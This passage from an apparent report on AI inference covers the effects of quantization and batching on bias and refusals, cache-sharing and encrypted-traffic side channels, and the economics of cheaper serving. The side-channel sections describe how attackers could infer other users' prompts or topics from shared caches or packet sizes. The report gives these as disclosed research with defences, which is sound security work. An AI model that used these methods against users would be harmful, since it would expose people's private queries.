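Bias changes less. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that 8-bit versions mostly behaved like the originals, while stronger compression slightly increased stereotyping and unfair decisions but reduced toxic language. The size of the effect varied by model. On one test of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, a 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.0 for bias, up from 3.8, while a 3-bit Qwen model stayed at 2.2.

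### What a shared cache can reveal

Prompt caching makes answers start sooner, by about a second for the 10,000-token prompt in the earlier example. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets a fast response can infer that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and found that seven, including Perplexity, Fireworks and OpenAI, shared caches among all their customers. At OpenAI, they found this sharing in a model that turns text into numbers for searching, but not in the chat model they tested. They told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes, such as giving each organisation a separate cache.

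Intermediaries can undo the separation between customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept their direct customers' caches apart in late 2025. But OpenRouter sent its users' requests through its own accounts, so each provider treated all of those users as one customer. Fahey detected cache sharing between OpenRouter users at all three providers, though at OpenAI it showed up in only 4.8% of requests. When users connected their own provider accounts to OpenRouter, their caches were separate again. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged it but had not announced a fix when the paper came out.

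Separate caches require more computation because users can no longer share the results for common prompt beginnings, as *Mirage* notes. For agents, the increase is modest. The agent described earlier needs prefill for 118,000 tokens per job. If its first 20,000 tokens were the same for everyone and already in a shared cache, it would need prefill for only 98,000, so a private cache adds about 20%. Some systems try to avoid this extra work by sharing only text they classify as not sensitive, so their success depends on how accurate that classification is.

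### What encrypted traffic can reveal

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. Speculative decoding adds a pattern to this traffic, because predictable text arrives several tokens at a time and surprising text arrives one token at a time. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) showed that somebody watching the network could use this pattern to identify users' queries.

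Encrypted traffic can reveal what users ask about even without speculative decoding. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained software to pick out questions about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They projected that if one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic, the software could find 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms. Packet sizes alone were usually enough, so most of this leak comes from sending answers piece by piece and would remain if the service used no efficiency methods. Microsoft's blog post about the research, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns that oppressive governments could use the method to find people who ask about protests, elections or banned material.

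OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add random text to each piece to disguise its length, and Mistral has a similar defence. Paganini, in *AI chat privacy at risk*, reports that in tests, Azure's version reduced the risk to a level of no practical use to an attacker. But McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences and found that none gave complete protection. One of these, sending fake packets, uses up to three times the bandwidth, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. Another, sending tokens in groups of five, would delay the text by about a tenth of a second at 42 tokens a second, which few readers would mind.

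### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Batching wouldn't change a model's output if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

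Changing the batch rarely affects refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) hand-checked the changes flagged by automatic scoring and estimated that changing the batch altered the behaviour in about 0.16% of cases. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more answers changed towards refusal than away from it.

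If changing the batch size changes 0.16% of results, repeating a test of 10,000 prompts with another batch size would change about 16 of them. That hardly matters when measuring a refusal rate of 89%, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. This variation also makes incidents harder to investigate, because engineers who resend the prompt that produced a harmful answer may get a harmless one.

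Quantization can make the problem worse. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method that rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights. In each of six models, rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. A researcher who runs such a model once could easily mistake an effect of batching for an effect of quantization.

Operators can avoid the variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Among 55 sensitive cases in Kadadekar's test, this cut the number of changed results from 22 to none. But the software is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching the whole batch to this software cut output from 931 tokens a second to 415, which would more than double the cost per token. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a cheaper method,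 which fills every decoding batch up to a fixed size with dummy requests so that the order of the sums never changes.

Repeatable serving is useful for investigating an incident. For a safety test before launch, it seems better to use the live settings and run each prompt several times, because the responses users get will vary.

### When to repeat the safety tests

| Change | Can it alter answers? | What to check |
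|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits for parameters or cache | Yes, sometimes greatly | Harmful and harmless requests, compared with the original model |
| A new batch size, chip or serving program | Slightly | A smaller set of prompts, repeated at the live settings |
| Standard speculative decoding or prompt caching | Not if the software works | Accuracy, and for caching, whether customers are kept apart |
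| A new way of sending answers | No | What an observer could learn from packet sizes and timing |

The condition in the third row matters, since the SGLang fault described earlier made an exact method give wrong answers.

The test also has to cover the copy users get. Moonshot already releases Kimi K3 mostly in 4 bits, so tests of the published model include the effects of that rounding. A host that cuts GLM-5.3 from 8 bits to 4 creates a copy that Z.ai may never have tested.

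Checking such a copy with a thousand prompts, each answered in 500 tokens, would cost about $2.20 at GLM-5.3's output price, plus a similar amount for a model to judge the answers. If the original refuses about 90% of the harmful prompts, a test of that size could detect a fall of 3 percentage points or more, which is enough to catch the worst losses described here but not the smallest.

These accidental losses probably add little to the danger from people determined to misuse a model, who can remove an open-weight model's refusals on purpose. The losses matter more to people who use a cheap host or an app on their phone and assume the model behaves like the one its developer tested.

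## Who gains from cheaper inference

Suppose better serving software cuts the cost of a task from $6 to $2, and the seller lowers its price from $10 to $7. The buyer gains $3, and the seller's margin rises by $1, from $4 to $5. The lower price also attracts new customers. If the seller used to do 100 tasks a day and now does 140, the daily gains are:

| Who gains | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
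| Existing buyers | 100 × $3 | $300 |
| New buyers | 40 × $1.50 | $60 |
| Seller | 140 × $5 − 100 × $4 | $300 |

The new buyers would not pay $10 for a task but will pay $7, so they value it at between $7 and $10. If their values are spread evenly, they gain $1.50 each on average. Buyers get three quarters of the saving on an existing task but 55% of the total gain. Economists call the buyers' part consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price. Some buyers are criminals, whose gains are mostly other people's losses.

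### What decides the split

Who gains from an improvement depends on who can use it. Suppose ten hosts sell the same open-weight model at a cost of $6 and a price of $6.50. If one host cuts its cost to $2 and keeps the method secret, it can charge $6.40, win customers and keep almost the whole saving. If the method is part of vLLM or another free program, all ten hosts install it, and competition pushes the price down to perhaps $2.50. A closed developer is more like the host with the secret. When OpenAI's Sol model rewrote low-level code and cut serving costs by 20%, only competition or the hope of selling more gave OpenAI a reason to share the saving with customers.

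If chips are scarce, their owners can take part of the saving from more efficient software. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 20 cents per million. New software doubles the output, which would cut the cost to 10 cents if the rent stayed the same. But if customers will buy all the extra tokens at 15 cents, hosts will compete for chips until the rent reaches $3 an hour. Customers then save 5 cents per million tokens, the chip's owner gets the other 5 cents, and the host is no better off.

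Competition between developers has increased. Du measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Two companies with equal shares would score 5,000, and five would score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34%.

One new competitor can make a large difference to prices. DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models came from market power, not cost. Outsiders don't know what o1 cost to run, but DeepSeek's accounts suggest that R1's price comfortably covered the rent on its chips. Du also finds that prices started to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 model arrived, but this finding is weaker because Du tested many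 dates and kept the one with the clearest break.

Buyers also have to switch models to gain much, because the list prices of existing models hardly change, as Zhu found. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许's article *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models. Switching is harder for a company that has to repeat security reviews or retrain its staff.

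### Business buyers

The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to September 2026 figures from Ramp, reported by Roytburg. The average company in that group therefore pays roughly 400 times as much as the average company outside it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) describes the group as mostly venture-funded firms in technology, finance and technical services.

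The firms that spend the most on AI get most of the dollar savings when prices fall. In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. If all this money went on tokens, a 20% price cut would save a typical top-1% firm $2,040 per employee per month and the median firm $3.26.

Companies have mostly used lower prices to buy more tokens. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while total AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If the two figures cover the same purchases, companies got about 29% more tokens for 2% more money. Some of the price drop may have come from caching or cheaper models, so their gain was probably smaller.

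Companies save money by giving routine work to cheaper models, but they still spend most of their AI budgets on frontier models. Among businesses on Ramp's platform, frontier models made up 45% of the tokens bought in early September, but 67.7% of spending that month and 69.5% in October. Based on the September figures, these businesses paid about 2.6 times as much for an average frontier token as for an average token from other models.

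#### How many companies use Chinese models

In Ramp's September count, only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used open-source or Chinese models, or 6.4% of those that pay for AI. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used in one week in July 2026, Fortune reported. Chinese models have since kept their lead among OpenRouter's users worldwide. Six of them accounted for 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

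These figures are compatible because Ramp counts companies and OpenRouter counts tokens. Imagine 1,000 firms. Of these, 964 buy a billion tokens a month each, directly from American developers. The other 36 buy 30 billion each through a platform like OpenRouter, where Chinese models process 57% of the tokens. If Chinese models cost 10 cents per million tokens and American ones cost $1, the Chinese share is:

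| What is counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Firms | 3.6% at most |
| Tokens on the platform | 57% |
| All tokens | 30% |
| All spending | 4% |

The real platform's users also aren't typical, and its data leave out sales through developers' own services, large cloud companies and private machines. YipitData, which sells market data, found that large cloud customers still preferred premium models and had increased those models' share of their tokens.

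Ramp's figure could be too high or too low. It counts businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, including closed ones, so Ramp thinks true use of open models is probably lower. But the figure can also miss indirect use. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and a firm that pays Cursor may not know or care where the model came from.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that companies buying AI for the first time still choose American developers, while those spending more on open models tend to be advanced users. The biggest savings have therefore gone mainly to companies with the staff to test several models and move work between them.

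### Developers

Roytburg reports that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens in early September, compared with 48 cents for OpenAI, and that Anthropic's average price had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. The gap partly reflects which models customers choose and how much of their input is cached, but it also suggests that many of Anthropic's customers would rather pay more than switch.

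Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, before research and other overheads. The Chinese news report *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (凤凰网, 2026) gives estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group for four developers. The figure for OpenAI comes from Dubach's blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, which cites press reports. The revenue figures are Epoch's estimates, as Stewart reported in October.

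| Company | Annualised revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 33% (2025) |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 45% (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% (first half of 2026) |

With ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot included, the six leading Chinese companies earn $11 billion, about a tenth of what the two American companies earn. Chinese developers have passed much more of the gain on to their users, through low prices and open weights.

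A high gross margin doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which it said cost much more than computing power bought on long ones. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

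According to Anthropic's accounts, lower prices on new model versions and negotiated discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so customers saved 3.4%. This figure excludes what customers gained from better models sold at the same price.

Short-term computing may have cost Anthropic more than the price cuts did. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on it. If Anthropic paid 50% more than it would have under long contracts, which is only a guess, the extra came to about $1.7 billion. In that case, chip suppliers would have gained almost three times as much from the chip shortage as customers gained from the price cuts.

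DeepSeek keeps a large part of the saving from its own engineering, but only on the tokens it sells itself. 张's Wallstreetcn article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports Epoch's estimate that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 70% to 80% on access to its V4 models, partly because it serves them efficiently. But of every $100 customers spend on DeepSeek's models, only about $8 goes to DeepSeek, which keeps about $6 after serving costs. Other hosts receive the rest.

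### Hosts, cloud companies and chipmakers

GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly other hosts can take sales of an open-weight model from its developer. Z.ai published the weights on 26 August 2026 and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, twelve competitors were selling it. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%.

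Users gained from the lower prices, but hosts probably kept little, because any of the 26 could undercut the others. A developer can try to reclaim some of the money through its licence. Reuters, cited by 张, reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering Kimi K3. At K3's usual output price of $15 per million tokens, that would be up to $4.50, leaving those companies much less room to cut prices. A court might not enforce such a licence, because it is still unsettled whether a model's weights can be copyrighted.

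Chip owners gain while demand exceeds supply. Over the winter of 2025–26, the rent for an H100, already an old model, rose by 65 cents an hour. Nvidia gains by selling newer chips at a gross margin of about 75%. If Amazon's and Google's chips force Nvidia to lower its prices, cloud companies and their customers will get more of the gain.

Cloud companies have spent most of their gains on expansion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after paying for operations and investments) of $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. In those six months, the five companies borrowed a net $163 billion. The spending will pay off only if demand for computing keeps growing.

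Long contracts move some of this risk to developers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic's yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money. More efficient serving would let it sell more tokens from the chips it has already committed to pay for. But if token prices fell faster than sales volume grew, its revenue would fall while it still owed the same amount.

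Smaller cloud companies and their lenders have less protection. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion in bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall. The bonds pay for data centres that some of these companies started building before they had customers.

### People who pay little or nothing

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. 张 cites press reports that ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, that about 5% of its users paid in 2025, and that OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year on inference for those who don't pay. That comes to about $4.56 per free user per year, or 38 cents a month.

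If serving costs halve, OpenAI's free users don't get a lower price, because they already pay nothing. OpenAI can keep the savings of about $2 billion a year, or spend them on looser limits or a better free model. Free users gain only if OpenAI spends the money on these improvements. They can't bargain over that, although they can move to another free chatbot.

MiniMax gives a rare look at how much a company keeps from its consumer apps. In the first nine months of 2025, about 28 million people a month used them and only 1.8 million paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for the company's services for developers and businesses. Advertising in its companion app Talkie, which brought in a fifth of the company's revenue, helped pay for free use. Consumers seem to have received nearly all the benefit of these apps, at least financially.

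Price data can't reveal how much a free service is worth to its users. Economists often estimate this consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month. If ChatGPT's free users wanted $5 on average, their surplus would be

855 million × $5 × 12 = $51 billion a year

That is 13 times what OpenAI spends on serving them, but at $1 a month it would be only about $10 billion. The answer also depends on what people are asked to give up. Someone who can switch to another free chatbot might give up ChatGPT for very little, but want far more to give up all chatbots.

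Only part of any such surplus comes from cheaper inference, because people would value chatbots even if serving costs had not fallen. To isolate that part, researchers would have to compare today's free services with what companies would have offered at the old costs, which would probably have been much more limited.

### Differences between countries

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. That is 0.4% of a $60,000 annual income, but 10% of a $2,400 one. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, and strong local competition also lowers prices. Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan, or $12, and MiniMax's standard video plan costs as little as 55 yuan, or $8.

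Serving costs limit how far a subscription price can fall. If a subscriber uses $4 of computing a month, a company loses money by charging $3. If the same use costs $1, a $3 subscription becomes profitable, and people who can't afford $20 a month could subscribe. The company may still choose to charge more.

For businesses, the value of AI depends partly on local wages. Suppose an agent saves an hour of office work. That hour is worth $30 in one country and $2 in another:

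| Cost of the agent's work | Gain where an hour costs $30 | Gain where an hour costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $27.00 | None, because hiring a person is cheaper |
| $0.30 | $29.70 | $1.70 |

Businesses in the richer country get most of their benefit while the agent is still expensive. The later price fall adds only 10% to their gain, but it makes the agent worth using in the poorer country for the first time. This comparison covers only work that a person would otherwise have done. An agent that gives medical advice where there is no doctor may be worth far more than an estimate based on local wages. Workers in either country can lose pay if the agent replaces them.

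Sellers' profits are distributed much more unevenly. The largest developers, cloud companies and chip designers are mostly American, so a country gains only as a buyer if it imports all its AI. Local firms can earn something from hosting open-weight models if they can get chips and electricity.

### Languages that need more tokens

At the same price per token, the same text can cost more in one language than in another. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and strings that were common in the sample text it learned from become single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, an ordinary English word often takes one token, while a word in a less common language breaks into several. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the basic units of computer text. A Burmese letter takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, so Burmese text starts with more pieces to combine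 into tokens.

Suppose a clinic pays $1 per million tokens and sends a model 10,000 English messages of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of $10. A second clinic sends the same messages in a language that needs three times as many tokens, so it pays $30. A tenfold price fall lowers the bills to $1 and $3. The difference shrinks from $20 to $2, but the second clinic still pays three times as much.

The extra tokens also take more time and memory. A model that writes 42 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 500-token answer in English, and 36 seconds to write the same answer in the other language, which needs three times as many tokens. Those tokens fill three times as much cache, so a long document may not fit within the model's limit.

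Better serving software lowers the cost of every token but doesn't change how many tokens the same text takes in different languages. To narrow that gap, the developer has to build the vocabulary from a wider range of languages before training. Individuals on a flat monthly subscription may not notice the gap unless their usage limits count tokens. Businesses that pay by the token bear the extra cost directly.

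### Whether cheaper inference equalises access

Leicht recalls that before reasoning models, $20 a month bought the best AI help available, and a president would have used the same language models he did. OpenAI then introduced a $200 subscription for its strongest reasoning model. Leicht and Ord both argue that when answers improve with more computing, people with more money can buy better answers. Cheaper inference lets them buy even more computing.

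Leicht thought it too early to say whether this inequality would matter much in practice, because that depends on how far affordable models trail the best. He was more confident that opponents of AI would describe it as a tool only the rich could afford, whatever the real gap, and that some people would call for governments to provide AI.

For much everyday work, people who can't afford the best model may not lose very much by using a cheaper one. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 57-fold difference. Many companies that could afford Fable chose not to use it. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and Ramp concluded that its extra performance wasn't worth the price to those businesses.

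Spending has not become much more equal as prices have fallen. Ramp's figures for monthly spending per employee are:

| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the top 1% of firms | $7,976 | $10,200 | up 28% |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 | up 37% |
| Ratio | 667 | 625 | down 6% |

Three months is a short period, and Ramp often revises its estimates. The figures also don't show how much computing each firm uses per question, since a software company may spend more because it gives AI more work. But they give little support to the idea that lower prices quickly bring ordinary firms up to the level of the heaviest users.

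Cheaper inference does more to equalise access when users only need a good enough answer than when they face an opponent. Suppose one user pays 1 cent per tax question and gets 90% of the answers right, while a richer user pays $1 and gets 97% right. If costs fall a hundredfold, the first user gets 97% for 1 cent. Even if the richer user now gets 99% for $1, the gap has shrunk from 7 points to 2. But in a dispute with the tax office or an insurer, the other side can also use the savings to prepare a stronger case. A person with a small budget may get much better help than before and still be no more likely to win.
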